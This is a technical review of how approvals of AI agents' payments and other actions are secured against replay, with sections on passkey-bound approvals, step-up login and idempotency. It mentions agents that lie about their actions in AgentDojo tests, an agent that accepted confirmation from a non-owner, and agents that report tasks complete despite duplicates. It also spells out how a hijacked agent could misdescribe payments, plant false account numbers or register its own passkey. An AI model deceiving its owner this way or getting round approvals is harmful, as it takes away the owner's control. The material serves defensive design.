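Participants judged 67.9% of the requests correctly with the standard wallet and 84.2% with the translations. Approvals of a dangerous request for permission to spend an unlimited amount fell from 36.5% to 9.8%, and approvals of a phishing request fell from 32.7% to 17.7%. Approvals of a harmless login rose from 61.5% to 86.3%, so participants were not simply refusing everything. However, approvals of a legitimate currency swap with a medium risk rating fell from 73.1% to 51.0%, so the new interface may have put some participants off it.

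This study tested real people, which the agent experiments did not, but it probably overstates how much explanations alone help. The new interface added explanatory sentences and risk labels at the same time, and a red label beside a dangerous request nearly gives away the answer. No participant had real money at stake. The paper also reports a sample of 128, but its percentages and main statistical tests match a total of 103.

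Translation can also introduce errors. Qin and Duan's software relies on fixed sentence patterns and a list of known request types, which suits wallets because most requests follow a few standard formats. Shell commands can do almost anything, so no set of patterns will cover them. A language model could write the explanation instead, but it could be misled by the text it reads, which the attacker may have written. A model's explanation should therefore be labeled and shown beside the exact terms, like the agent's own explanation.

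### Passkeys sign what they do not show

A passkey device doesn't display what it signs, so the owner relies on the web page that requested the signature to show it. A malicious page could display the £5,000 payment to Example Ltd but send the device the digest of a different payment.

In ASU, the gateway sends this page straight to the owner's phone, and the agent's credentials don't work there. A hijacked agent therefore can't mount the attack, but someone who took over the gateway's page could. The signature would still be valid, so in a dispute it would prove which action the owner's device signed, but not what the owner saw.

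A device with its own screen closes this gap. *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs* (Alhanahnah and Chadwick, 2016) describes several that banks or researchers have built. IBM's version plugged into a computer's USB port, opened its own encrypted connection to the bank, and showed the details of each transfer beside buttons to confirm or abort. UBS, a Swiss bank, sold it to customers for about €50. Such a device both shows and confirms the payment on trusted hardware, so the remaining weakness is that the person reading the screen may miss a wrong detail.

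### Whether people notice a changed account number

Bank customers have been checking transaction details before approving payments for about two decades, as an agent's approver must, and researchers have tested how well they do it. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008), 92 participants made payments and received text messages containing the payment details and a code. The researchers altered some of the account numbers. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports that 21% of attacks succeeded when half the digits had changed, and 61% when only one digit in eight had changed.

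An attacker would rarely control an account whose number differs from the right one by a single digit, so 21% is the more realistic figure. That is still high for people who had the correct details in front of them. International account numbers are harder to check because they can be 30 characters long.

Alhanahnah and Chadwick had a device read the payment aloud as well as display it, to help users notice changes. Ten students each made two sets of payments, and the researchers changed one digit of one account number in each set. Seven missed the change when they only saw the number, and four missed it when they also heard it. In a larger online trial, 12% of participants caught a change with the display alone and 33% with speech. Both online figures are low partly because many of the paid participants seem to have clicked through without reading.

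Haupert and Gabert asked 100 online-banking customers to pay two invoices, using the security method they each used at home. On the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the account number and showed the false number on the computer's confirmation page. Most participants didn't check the payment at all. Many others checked the details against the computer screen instead of the invoice, so the false numbers matched.

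A hijacked agent could exploit an owner's habit of checking the trusted card against the chat. It could tell the owner in the chat that Example Ltd has moved to account 87654321, then request a payment to that account. The card would correctly show 87654321, which would match the chat. The check only protects the owner if the number they compare with the card comes from somewhere the agent can't write to, such as the original invoice or the company's records.

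More recent evidence comes from logins. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025), in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, had 65 people approve login requests on a phone. Each request showed a code of four or six characters, and participants were supposed to approve the request only if the login page showed the same code. They accepted more than 95% of genuine requests and about half of the fraudulent ones. Shorter codes made no significant difference. Matching six characters is easier than checking an account number against an invoice, so this result gives little reason to think people have improved since 2008.

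Software can do the comparison, so that less depends on the approver's eyesight. Alzomai and colleagues proposed having a phone photograph the payment on the computer screen and compare it with the bank's message, but the phone misread about one photograph in five. A gateway for agents can compare records directly. ASU, for instance, checks whether a recipient is new, which would draw attention to a changed account number beside a familiar company name.

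The other remedy is to have the person enter the details again. Alhanahnah and Chadwick describe a card reader, common in Germany at the time, on which customers retyped part of the payment details. The reader computed a code from what they typed, and the bank rejected the payment if the code didn't match. Mistyping a digit therefore only lost the customer a little time, while carelessly pressing "confirm" on a display could lose them the money. Alhanahnah and Chadwick concluded that this reader might be preferable to their own talking device. For large payments to new accounts, an agent's approval page could similarly leave the account number blank for the owner to copy from the invoice.

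## Step-up authentication: an approval the agent cannot produce itself

An approval is worthless if the agent can give it itself, even when the approval is tied to the right payment and described accurately. Services that need to confirm a person is present often use step-up authentication, which requires a fresh or stronger login before a sensitive action. Whether this protects the company's £5,000 depends on what the proof covers and whether it passes through the agent.

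### How a service asks for a fresh login

Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, set out the standard way to do this, known as RFC 9470. It builds on OAuth, the rules by which an application gets an access token from an authorization server. In the example, the authorization server is the bank's login service:

1. The application asks the bank to pay £5,000 to Example Ltd, using the token it got when the owner logged in that morning.
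2. The bank decides that this login is too old or too weak for the payment. It refuses and returns a challenge stating what it would accept.
3. The application sends the owner's browser to the login service with the bank's requirements.
4. The owner logs in again, and the login service issues a new token that records when and how.
5. The application repeats the payment request with the new token.
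6. The bank checks the recorded time and method, then makes the payment.

The challenge in step 2 might look like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication",
  acr_values="passkey", max_age="60"
```

The field `acr_values` lists the kinds of login the bank accepts, using names that the bank and the login service both understand (the name "passkey" is invented for this example). The field `max_age` sets the maximum number of seconds since the owner last responded to a login prompt. Renewing a token doesn't change the recorded login time, so an application can't use renewal to make an old login look new. If the owner can't log in by the required method, the login service should return an error instead of a weaker token.

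The new token identifies the owner and the application, and it may carry a general permission such as "purchase", but it contains no amount or payee. So the bank learns that someone able to log in as the owner did so within the last minute, but not that the owner agreed to pay £5,000 to Example Ltd. The owner may have thought the agent needed the login to download a statement. A hijacked agent could also wait for the new token and use it to pay a different account, which RFC 9470 does nothing to prevent.

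Dynamic linking closes this gap for the amount and payee of online payments in Europe. *OAuth 2.0 step-up authorization challenge proto* (Lombardo, Babeanu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a challenge for OAuth that could carry both details.

### The independence test

A password and a one-time code are normally two factors, but someone who types both into the same phishing page gives the attacker both. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same reasoning to agents. An approval is a real second factor only if controlling the agent doesn't help an attacker produce it.

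They assume that the attacker controls the model, its tools, its chat with the user, the machine it runs on and any credential stored there. An approval fails the test if this attacker can do any of the following:

- **Read it:** see or reconstruct a response that the system would accept.
- **Forge it:** compute such a response without the user.
- **Answer it:** reply through a channel that the agent can write to.
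- **Reuse it:** run the approved action twice, run it in another session, or run a different action instead.

An approval also fails if the attacker can alter the trusted part of what the approver sees. A method meets the formal definition if, when the user is honest, any attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible probability of getting an unapproved action to run.

| Approval method | What someone who controls the agent can do | Independent of the agent? |
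|---|---|---|
| "Yes" typed in the agent's chat | Write the answer | No |
| One-time code typed in that chat | Read the code and use it for another action | No |
| Passkey on the agent's own machine | Start the signing process and control the page around it | No |
| Push notification to the owner's phone | Trigger notifications at will | Only with exact terms and a trusted display |
| Passkey on the owner's phone | Request a signature but not make one | Only with exact terms and a trusted display |

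A "yes" typed in the chat is the most obviously inadequate form of approval. Kodathala and colleagues cite a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week red-team study, in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner.

A one-time code is harder to fake. An authenticator app on the owner's phone typically computes six digits from the current time and a secret shared with the server. But once the owner types the code into the chat, the agent can read it and use it for any payment. In the AgentDojo tests where the agent lied about its action, one-time codes did no better than a card the agent had written. If the agent's machine holds the shared secret, the agent can compute codes without the owner.

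A passkey leaves nothing for the agent to copy and reuse, because the private key stays in the authenticator and each signature is valid for only one challenge. The signature also covers the address of the website that requested it. If a hijacked agent sent the owner to a fake bank page, the owner might type a one-time code there, and the attacker could pass it to the real bank within seconds. A passkey signature from the fake page would carry the wrong address, so the bank would reject it.

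These advantages are weaker when the passkey is on the agent's own machine. An attacker probably can't extract the key from good hardware, but they can start a signing request, disguise it as an ordinary login and wait for the owner to touch the fingerprint reader. They might also record a PIN as the owner types it. A passkey that syncs from the phone to the agent's machine has the same problem.

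Using the phone's passkey for an ordinary RFC 9470 login is not enough either. The login authenticates the user strongly, but the application still gets a token it could use to pay anyone, so the passkey's signature has to cover the payment itself.

A push notification with an "approve" button also keeps the answer away from the agent. But the agent can trigger one at any time, and the owner may eventually approve a request they didn't start. If the notification mentions only a login, an attacker can use the approval for any action that the login allows.

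### A passkey signature on the payment

ASU, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, has the owner's phone sign the payment with an ordinary passkey. The agent holds only a session token for submitting calls, and the gateway holds the bank credentials. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of best practices by engineers from companies including OpenAI and Amazon, also bars the language model from accessing credentials.

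The £5,000 payment would go through the gateway as follows:

1. The agent submits the call. The gateway puts it in canonical form, computes its digest (D1) and consults a policy that can allow the call, refuse it or require approval.
2. If the policy requires approval, the gateway stores the call and gives the agent an approval number. The agent doesn't receive the text of the approval card or the passkey challenge.
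3. The owner opens the approval page on their phone, directly from the gateway. The page shows the payment and asks the phone to sign a challenge.
4. The owner unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint or PIN, and the phone signs.
5. The gateway checks the signature against the owner's public key. It also checks that the signature came from the right page and that the owner unlocked the device. It keeps the signature as a receipt.
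6. The agent returns with the approval number. The gateway marks the approval as consumed and makes the payment from its stored copy of the call.

In an ordinary login, the passkey challenge is a random value with no meaning. ASU instead computes it from a short text about the approval, such as:

```json
{"approval_id":"A17","digest":"D1","grant_digest":null,"nonce":"8f3c","tag":"ASU-APPROVAL-v2"}
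```

The challenge is the SHA-256 hash of this text, so the owner's signature is valid only for the payment with digest D1. The phone needs no special software because it signs this challenge the same way it signs a login. The tag marks the signature as an ASU approval so that it isn't confused with signatures made for other purposes. The `grant_digest` field stays empty unless the owner also gives standing permission for similar payments.

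The gateway must also have the owner's public key. If the owner has not yet registered a passkey, a hijacked agent could register its own and approve its own payments. ASU therefore requires a one-time token, sent to the owner by a separate route, before it accepts a first passkey.

### What the proof establishes

The Tamarin proof by Kodathala and colleagues assumes an attacker who chooses every tool call and every word of the agent's explanations. The attacker also sees all the gateway's replies and all the passkey signatures, and can send the gateway any message.Besides the binding results described earlier, Tamarin proved that an approval can lead to at most one execution. That result needs none of the three hypotheses below. The guarantee that the owner's device signed the action needs only the one about registration, while the guarantee that the owner approved it needs all three. Removing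 any one of them leads Tamarin to an attack:

| Hypothesis | Attack if it is false |
|---|---|
| The owner decides from the trusted display and ignores the agent's explanation | The agent gets approval by misdescribing the payment |
| Only the device's holder can register an owner's first passkey | The agent registers its own passkey and approves its own actions |
| The gateway's page shows the action that the phone is about to sign | The page shows one action and gets a signature for another |

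Tamarin also confirmed that weaker designs, which accept a "yes" in the chat or a one-time code relayed through it, can let an action run that the owner never approved.

The proof covers a simplified model of the protocol, so it can't rule out mistakes in the gateway's 5,600 lines of Python. It also relies on an assumption about the owner's attention, which the experiments with bank customers give little reason to take for granted.

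### Whether the phone made a difference

In the experiments, the phone itself added nothing measurable. Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with a version that showed the same trusted display on the agent's own machine, with no phone and no signature. The two designs performed identically in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. The other three differed because only ASU offered standing permission for similar actions.

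The attacker in these experiments controlled the agent but never the screen showing the confirmation. Confirming on the agent's machine was therefore as safe as confirming on the phone, so the experiments could not detect the phone's main advantage. The result is still useful to a developer deciding what to build first, because the protection in these tests came from binding and the trusted display, and a phone prompt without them would be a poor substitute.

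A second device should help when an attacker has compromised the agent's machine. A coding agent that runs commands under the owner's account might be able to click an on-screen button, cover the window with a fake one or alter the program that displays it, but none of this would let it press a button on a separate phone.

Whether a confirmation is independent of the agent depends more on what the agent can control than on the number of devices. If the agent runs on a vendor's servers and can't control the owner's laptop, a confirmation on the laptop is already independent. If the owner has let the agent operate their phone, a confirmation there is no longer independent. Kodathala and colleagues did not test whether people read more carefully on a separate device, which would need a study with real users.

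### Signed records for later disputes

A passkey approval also leaves evidence that an unsigned button click does not. Suppose the owner later denies having approved the £5,000 payment. An auditor can take the stored details, recompute the digest and the challenge, and check the signature with the owner's public key. If the signature is valid, the owner's passkey signed for exactly this payment. The auditor needs the full details as well as the digest, because nobody can recover the payment details from the digest.

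Kodathala and colleagues report that an auditor can verify a signed approval record offline, without trusting the gateway. An ordinary log entry that reads "approved" is much weaker evidence, since whoever runs the software could have added it later. By their reading, none of the ten agent runtimes they audited produces a signed approval record that an outsider can verify.

The type of signature matters too. An earlier gateway by Kodathala, aiAuthZ, protected its receipts with a shared key, so anyone who could check a receipt could also make one. Such a receipt would prove little in a dispute between the owner and the company running the gateway. A passkey avoids this problem because its public key can be used to check signatures but not to create them.

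A valid signature doesn't prove what the owner saw, or even that the owner unlocked the phone. The company also needs reliable records of who registered the passkey, or the owner can claim that the key was never theirs.

### Approval through a login service

Companies can have users approve actions on a phone without building a gateway like ASU. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines CIBA, a standard for contacting a user on a separate device. Its examples include a bank teller verifying a customer and a shopper authorizing a payment at a till with a smartphone.

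For the £5,000 payment, the application would send the login service a request that identifies the owner. The service would immediately return a request number and contact the owner's phone. After the owner logs in and approves on the phone, the application would receive an access token. The owner's password or passkey never passes through the agent.

Kasselman and colleagues suggest CIBA for agents. Under their draft, a confirmation in the agent's own interface is sufficient authorization only if it corresponds to a permission that the authorization server has issued. They acknowledge that CIBA fits agents imperfectly, because only the client can start the process and the need for confirmation may arise partway through a task.

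CIBA keeps the owner's answer out of the agent's reach, but the core standard does little to show what the owner is approving. The application may send a short "binding message", such as a random code, to appear on both devices so that the owner can match them. This message isn't meant to describe the payment in full. The application supplies the text, so a hijacked agent that controls the application could write something reassuring.

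An extension to OAuth can add structured details such as the amount and payee, and the identity company Auth0 offers this combination for agents. Kodathala and colleagues point out that it still differs from ASU in two ways: the system requesting approval supplies the details, and the result is a token that works for whoever holds it, without the user's signature on the details.

CIBA also lets a login service require a secret code from the user before it contacts their phone. The code prevents strangers from sending prompts, but an agent that learns it could keep sending them.

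### Letting the agent relay the challenge

In the April 2026 draft *OAuth 2.0 Agents Native Authorization via Structured Elicitation*, Besozzi proposed routing the authentication challenge through the agent. When an operation needs stronger authentication, the authorization server describes a form, such as one with a box for a six-digit code. The agent's software shows the form, the owner types in the code from an authenticator app, and the software sends it back. The server then issues a token, which Besozzi treats as cryptographic proof that a person completed the challenge.

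This is convenient because the owner stays in the conversation instead of switching to a browser, and a common format would let different agents work with different login services. The approach builds on a protocol described in *OAuth for First-Party Apps* (Parecki, 2026), in which a company's own app collects login details and forwards them. When engineers debated that protocol on a standards mailing list, Dick Hardt (2024) argued for documenting it because companies that run both the login service and the protected service would otherwise invent their own methods, and a shared one would probably be more secure.

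The software around the model could also forward the code without showing it to the model, so a prompt injection that hijacked only the model could not read the code. This design would still fail the independence test of Kodathala and colleagues, who count that software as part of the agent. Their assumption is right for an agent that can run commands on the same machine, but it may be too strict for one that can only propose tool calls.

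Neil Madden objected in the same mailing-list debate that the protocol encourages people to type credentials directly into apps, which weakens protection against phishing. Parecki acknowledges the risk. A fake app could collect the credentials, and users who get used to entering them in new places may find it harder to recognize false prompts. The protocol is therefore meant for apps that the login service highly trusts and that belong to the same company. An agent from one company that pays from an account at an unrelated bank doesn't qualify.

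Besozzi's draft also conflicts with the Model Context Protocol (2025), its model for showing forms. The protocol bars servers from using forms to request secrets that grant access or authorize transactions, and a one-time code is such a secret. The server must instead send the user to a web page, so that the secret doesn't pass through the application. Vercel, a web hosting company, describes the same division between forms and web pages in the protocol's July 2026 version. Besozzi's draft recommends a web page for passkeys when a third party makes the agent, but its example for one-time codes uses a form. Its security section contained only "TBD", and the draft was due to expire on 5 October 2026.

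Some applications can show forms but can't send users to a web page. The Model Context Protocol (2026) prohibits servers from sending an application a type of request that the application doesn't support. For these applications, the Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard for connecting agents to applications, prohibits using a form for sensitive information instead. The agent has to find another safe method or abandon the operation.

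For a £5,000 payment, the security objections outweigh the convenience. The agent can still tell the owner that an approval is waiting and link to the page. Under the Agent Client Protocol, accepting the link means only agreeing to open it, so the bank should wait for the result from its own page. A hijacked agent could link to a fake page, which is another reason for the bank to ask for a passkey rather than a code on its own page.

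## Single use: how an approval is consumed and how it can be replayed

An owner who approves a £5,000 payment to Example Ltd expects one payment. Binding and a passkey don't guarantee this, because a second payment with the same details has the same digest, so the owner's signature is still valid for it. The gateway must also keep a record of which approvals have been used.

### Nonce, expiry and consumption

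Kodathala and colleagues require every approval to have a nonce and an expiry time. They also require the gateway to consume the approval in one indivisible step, so that it causes at most one execution.

The nonce makes every challenge different, even for identical payments. If the owner pays Example Ltd £5,000 in March and again in April, the two challenges contain different nonces, so the March signature isn't valid for the April payment.

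The expiry time limits how long an unused approval stays valid. Suppose the agent crashes before paying and the owner pays the invoice by hand. Without an expiry time, the old approval could cause a second payment when someone restarts the agent a month later. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that lets an agent use a password or key without seeing it. The random value that makes each request fresh expires within minutes.

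Consuming an approval means permanently recording that it has been used. Without this record, a hijacked agent could present the same approval hundreds of times before a five-minute expiry, even if the approval contains a nonce.

### Two workers and one approval

A gateway usually runs several workers, which are copies of the same program that handle requests in parallel. Suppose each worker first checks that an approval is unused and then marks it as consumed in a separate step. If the agent sends the same request twice, by mistake or deliberately, this can happen:

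| Time | Worker A | Worker B | Record of approval A17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Reads the record | | Approved |
| 1 ms | | Reads the record | Approved |
| 2 ms | Marks A17 as consumed | | Consumed |
| 3 ms | | Marks A17 as consumed | Consumed |
| 4 ms | Sends £5,000 | | Consumed |
| 5 ms | | Sends £5,000 | Consumed |

Both workers followed the rules, and the company has paid £10,000. Checking the record a second time would shorten the time between checking the approval and marking it as used, but not eliminate it.

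The solution is to have the database do both at once:

```sql
UPDATE approvals
SET state = 'consumed'
WHERE id = 'A17' AND state = 'approved' AND expires_at > now();
```

The database changes the record only if it is still marked "approved", and no other update can come between the check and the change. It then returns the number of records changed to each worker. Worker A gets 1 and sends the payment, while worker B gets 0 and stops. Xu and colleagues use such conditional updates in their prototype. For each of 282 high-risk actions, they had eight workers compete for the same approval and never saw more than one succeed.

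All the workers have to use the same authoritative record, because two databases that copy changes to each other after a delay could each accept the approval once.

### Ways of reusing an approval

Marking a token as consumed stops only the simplest kind of replay:

| Kind of reuse | Example | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Old token | The agent presents A17 again after the payment | A permanent record that A17 is spent |
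| Wrong session or agent | Another agent copies A17 and presents it first | Naming the session and agent in the approval, and checking who presents it |
| Several tokens from one confirmation | The agent asks for a token twice, and the issuer bases both on the owner's single "yes" | Recording use against the confirmation instead of the token |
| Repeat after a crash | The bank pays, then the agent's software restarts from a point before the payment | A record that survives the restart, and a label that lets the bank recognize the repeat |

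After a crash, many agent runtimes resume from their latest saved checkpoint. If the "consumed" mark is stored in the same saved state, rolling back to a checkpoint made before the approval was used makes it usable again. Kodathala and colleagues found this in five runtimes: the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google ADK, Agno and Pydantic AI. Two earlier releases of Agno executed an approved call twice even without a rollback. The approval checks in CrewAI and AutoGen avoided the problem by requiring a new approval for every call.

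In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used such a rollback to make two payments with one approval in LangGraph. The payment went through, but a later operation in the same step failed, so LangGraph returned to its last checkpoint, where the payment still appeared outstanding. The attacker only had to cause a failure at the right moment, without altering the checkpoint or the payment service.

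Even a normal resumption can repeat an action. When a person approves a request in LangGraph, the runtime starts the paused step again from the beginning. If that step emails the supplier before asking the owner to approve the payment, the supplier gets the email twice. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) confirmed this behavior, which LangGraph documents. Three other frameworks kept the completed work, as did Temporal, a workflow engine that writes each result to a journal and reads it back after a restart. A LangGraph developer can avoid this by putting the email in a separate step that finishes before the approval step begins.

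### The bank pays but the acknowledgement is lost

Xu and colleagues focus on a failure in which every token is new and the agent may be perfectly honest. For the £5,000 invoice, it would go like this:

1. The owner confirms the payment.
2. The software that issues tokens creates a single-use token, T1.
3. The agent presents T1. The gateway marks it as consumed, and the bank pays Example Ltd.
4. The connection drops before the bank's acknowledgement reaches the agent.
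5. The agent, which has seen only an error, requests the payment again.
6. The issuer still has the owner's confirmation on file, so it creates a new token, T2.
7. Nobody has used T2 before, so the gateway accepts it and the bank pays another £5,000.

The single-use rule worked, since each token was used for only one payment, but the issuer mistakenly treated one confirmation as permission for two payments. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay.

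To see how often agents make the second request, they gave 282 high-risk actions to three families of language models and left the outcome of each action uncertain. Across 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time:

| What the agent experienced | Runs with a repeated proposal |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
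| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The three model families asked again 36% to 44% of the time after something had gone wrong, so duplicate payments should be much rarer in ordinary use.

Other evidence suggests that the best models can handle a lost acknowledgement well. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated business tasks, such as charging customers and sending emails. When an acknowledgement went missing, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first whether the action had gone through.

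The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues counted proposals, while Li counted duplicate effects, and Li's agents could check what had happened. Li's instructions also told the agents to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% across six models, counting only the faults that a lookup could resolve. A developer can therefore reduce the problem with a good model and clear instructions, but an approval system shouldn't depend on either.

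### Counting payments against a budget

Xu and colleagues define an authorization by three things, none of which is a token:

- **The action**, including the user it belongs to, its complete arguments in canonical form and the resource it affects.
- **The confirmation event**, meaning the particular occasion on which the user agreed.
- **The budget**, *b*, which is the number of times the action may happen.

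For the invoice, the action is paying £5,000 to Example Ltd's account, the event is the owner's tap on the phone at 10:02, and *b* is 1. The session and the agent's identity restrict who can use the authorization, but changing them doesn't create a new authorization. An agent that restarts in a new session therefore can't use the same tap to make a second payment.

A system can then count three things for each authorization. Issuances are the uses it has made available, admissions are the uses it has let through for execution, and effects are the payments that the bank has actually made. A sound system maintains:

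**effects ≤ admissions ≤ issuances ≤ *b***

In the lost-acknowledgement case, T2 raises the number of issuances to 2 when *b* is 1, so the system should have stopped at step 6. To do that, it needs a lasting record of the action and the confirmation. The confirmation also needs a stable identifier. Without one, if the phone resends the same answer after a network fault, the server could record it as a new event and count one tap as two authorizations.

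### Issued, Prepared and Committed

The designer also has to decide whether the gateway records an approval as used before or after it pays. If the gateway pays first and crashes before updating the record, it will pay again after restarting. If it records the use first and crashes before paying, it will never pay.

Wu and colleagues tried both orders in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and inserted a failure between the two steps. Acting first went wrong in 90 workflows and recording first in 93, so changing the order doesn't solve the problem. These figures don't show how often crashes cause harm, because the researchers chose the worst moment for the failure.

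Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, adds a state for the period when the outcome is unknown. Each permitted use, or slot, goes through three states:

| State | Meaning | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | The owner has approved the payment and nobody has used the approval | The gateway can prepare the payment, or someone can revoke the approval |
| Prepared | The gateway has let the payment through, and the bank may or may not have made it | The gateway can finish the payment or try it again |
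| Committed | The gateway has recorded the bank's receipt | Nothing further |

CapLease also gives each slot an idempotency key, a label that lets the bank recognize a repeated request and avoid performing it twice. It computes the key by hashing the authorization's record number, the slot number and the tool name, so every retry of the same slot produces the same key.

With these additions, the lost acknowledgement is harmless:

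1. The owner confirms the payment. CapLease creates record R1 for this action and this confirmation, with one slot in the Issued state.
2. The gateway moves the slot to Prepared and computes its key, K1.
3. The gateway sends the payment request with K1. The bank pays and stores K1 with the receipt.
4. The acknowledgement is lost, so the slot stays in Prepared.
5. The agent asks again. CapLease already has a record for this action and confirmation, so it returns R1 instead of creating a new one.
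6. The gateway sends the request again with K1. The bank finds K1 in its records and returns the original receipt without paying.
7. The gateway checks that the receipt carries K1 and moves the slot to Committed.

### The token format made no difference

Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with a simpler design, the Server Ledger. CapLease gives the agent's software a signed document listing the terms of the authorization, while the Server Ledger keeps the terms on the server and gives the software only a reference to the record. Both use the same database records and the same three states.

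The researchers tried to replay each of the 282 actions by requesting a new token after the payment, racing eight workers, stealing an unused approval, retrying after a crash and presenting the owner's confirmation again. None of these attacks succeeded against either design.

They also killed and restarted the software in 12,000 test schedules, covering 12 possible failure points. No spent approval became usable again and no slot ran twice, as long as the receiving service respected the idempotency key. The system also allowed every permitted use in 1,128 tests with budgets of 1, 2, 5 or 10. The three steps took less than a millisecond on average.

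A company with one approval server can therefore get this protection from ordinary database tables, without a special token. The signed document may still be useful when separate programs need to inspect the terms.

Both designs assume that nobody restores an old copy of the ledger. If an administrator restores yesterday's backup, approvals that the company used today will look unused. The bank could still catch the repeats if it kept the keys.

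Ordinary single-use tokens did badly in the comparison because the issuer created a new one for each of the 4,036 repeated requests. Xu and colleagues report the same weakness in SUDP, but this seems unfair to SUDP's published design, because their test let the system make a new grant from an old confirmation. In the design Yu and colleagues describe, each grant needs the user's signature over a new random value, so the agent would have to ask the user again.

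### When the bank ignores the key

CapLease can limit how often it lets a payment through, but it can't control what the bank does with a repeated request. If the bank ignores K1 at step 6, it pays a second time even though the gateway admitted only one payment, so effects exceed admissions. Xu and colleagues ran this case as a control and got duplicate effects, as they expected.

An alternative is to ask the bank whether the payment went through before sending it again. This works if the payment has already happened, but not if the request is still on its way. In Li's experiments, some requests timed out and then took effect 90 seconds later. The six strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of these runs. They checked, found nothing and tried again, and then both requests went through. Khan found that the agent's own software can also cause delayed effects, because some frameworks report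 a timeout while the tool is still running.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose the network has lost one request and delayed another. Until the delayed request arrives, every check on either one finds no payment. An agent that eventually resends the lost request will also resend the delayed one, unless it knows the longest possible delay.

Waiting works if the longest delay is short and known. With a 90-second delay, software that waited 120 seconds before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour got 84% right, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When every action had an idempotency key, attached automatically by the software, 94% of runs were right and the average run took a minute and a half.

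Sometimes the network delivers a request twice. The agent sees no error, so it has no reason to check, and the strongest models produced duplicates in 74% of the runs where this happened. Only a key attached to the original request can prevent these duplicates.

When every service accepted keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, with no other change. The models attached keys in 98% of runs without being told to. Most of the remaining duplicates came from retries whose first attempt had no key. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both times the action happened twice. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The gateway should therefore choose the key and replace any key the model supplies.

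If a bank doesn't accept keys, the gateway should stop after an unclear result and ask a person to find out what happened. Li found that agents often did this when they couldn't look up the result, and they duplicated 13% of those actions. When they could look it up but the service had no keys, they duplicated about 30%. The lookup missed delayed requests, which gave the agents false confidence.

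Many programming libraries automatically resend a failed request without telling the model. With this setting, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so its report can't be relied on to reveal duplicates.

### Approvals that have no effect

The owner can also approve a payment that Example Ltd never receives. Single use doesn't prevent this because it only guarantees that the payment happens at most once.

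*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agent software carries out the actions people approve. CrewAI left 336 of 672 approved actions undone. It had saved the approvals but didn't return to the approved step after the pause. Google ADK carried out only one of two cancellations when a person approved both in one reply, in all three tasks tested and with all three models. ADK lost no approved actions when the approvals arrived separately.

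The CrewAI figure comes from particular workflow designs, in which parallel branches join or the software chooses between routes, so it isn't a general failure rate. CrewAI did block all 672 actions that the person had rejected, so a test that checked only for unauthorized actions would have given it a perfect score.

Deng and colleagues recommend keeping a list of approved actions that are still pending and removing each one only when there is evidence that it happened. CrewAI completed all 672 approved actions after they repaired its record of unfinished steps.

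**The action fails after the gateway consumes the approval.** If the result is unclear, the gateway should leave the payment in Prepared and retry with the same key. If the bank definitely refused the payment, perhaps because the account has closed, the gateway should close the record and tell the owner that no money moved. It should never make the approval available under a new key just because it received an error.

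**The challenge expires before the person answers.** Silence should count as a refusal, so there is no approval to consume. In *Faramesh*, a waiting action can end through approval, rejection or a timeout. If the owner taps "approve" an hour too late, the page should say that the payment did not go ahead. Otherwise, the owner may assume that Example Ltd has been paid. The agent can then ask again with a new nonce.

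An approval can also expire before the agent uses it, and the agent then needs a new one. CapLease checks the expiry time before moving a slot to Prepared. A payment in Prepared should be allowed to finish, because the bank may already have made it.

An owner may change their mind after approving an action. Deng and colleagues tested this in Agno by withdrawing one approved transfer and approving another in the same message. In all four cases, Agno carried out the withdrawn transfer before it processed the message. A withdrawal therefore has to change the approval record. CapLease can revoke a slot in the Issued state, and the ledger determines whether the revocation or the payment came first. CapLease can't revoke a slot once it is in the Prepared state, so the owner has to try to cancel the payment with the bank.

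**The wrong party tries to use the approval.** If another agent copies the approval and presents it first, the attempt fails because CapLease checks the presenter's identity before changing the slot's state. The rightful agent can still pay. SUDP also names the party that may use a grant, but it consumes the random value even if a later check fails. This limits an attacker to one attempt per value, but it also lets a faulty or malicious request waste the owner's approval and force the agent to ask again. For a payment, checking identity first seems better, because signatures already make guessing impractical and each wasted approval interrupts the owner again.

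### A retry or a second purchase

An hour later, the owner might want to pay Example Ltd another £5,000. The new payment would have the same details as a retry of the first, so the system needs other information to tell them apart.

Some designs include the time of the request in the idempotency key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the key from the agent, the action, its details and the period in which the request falls. If each period lasts ten minutes, a request at 10:09 and its retry at 10:11 get different keys, so the bank pays twice. Two identical purchases at 10:01 and 10:05 get the same key, so the bank pays only once even if the owner wants both.

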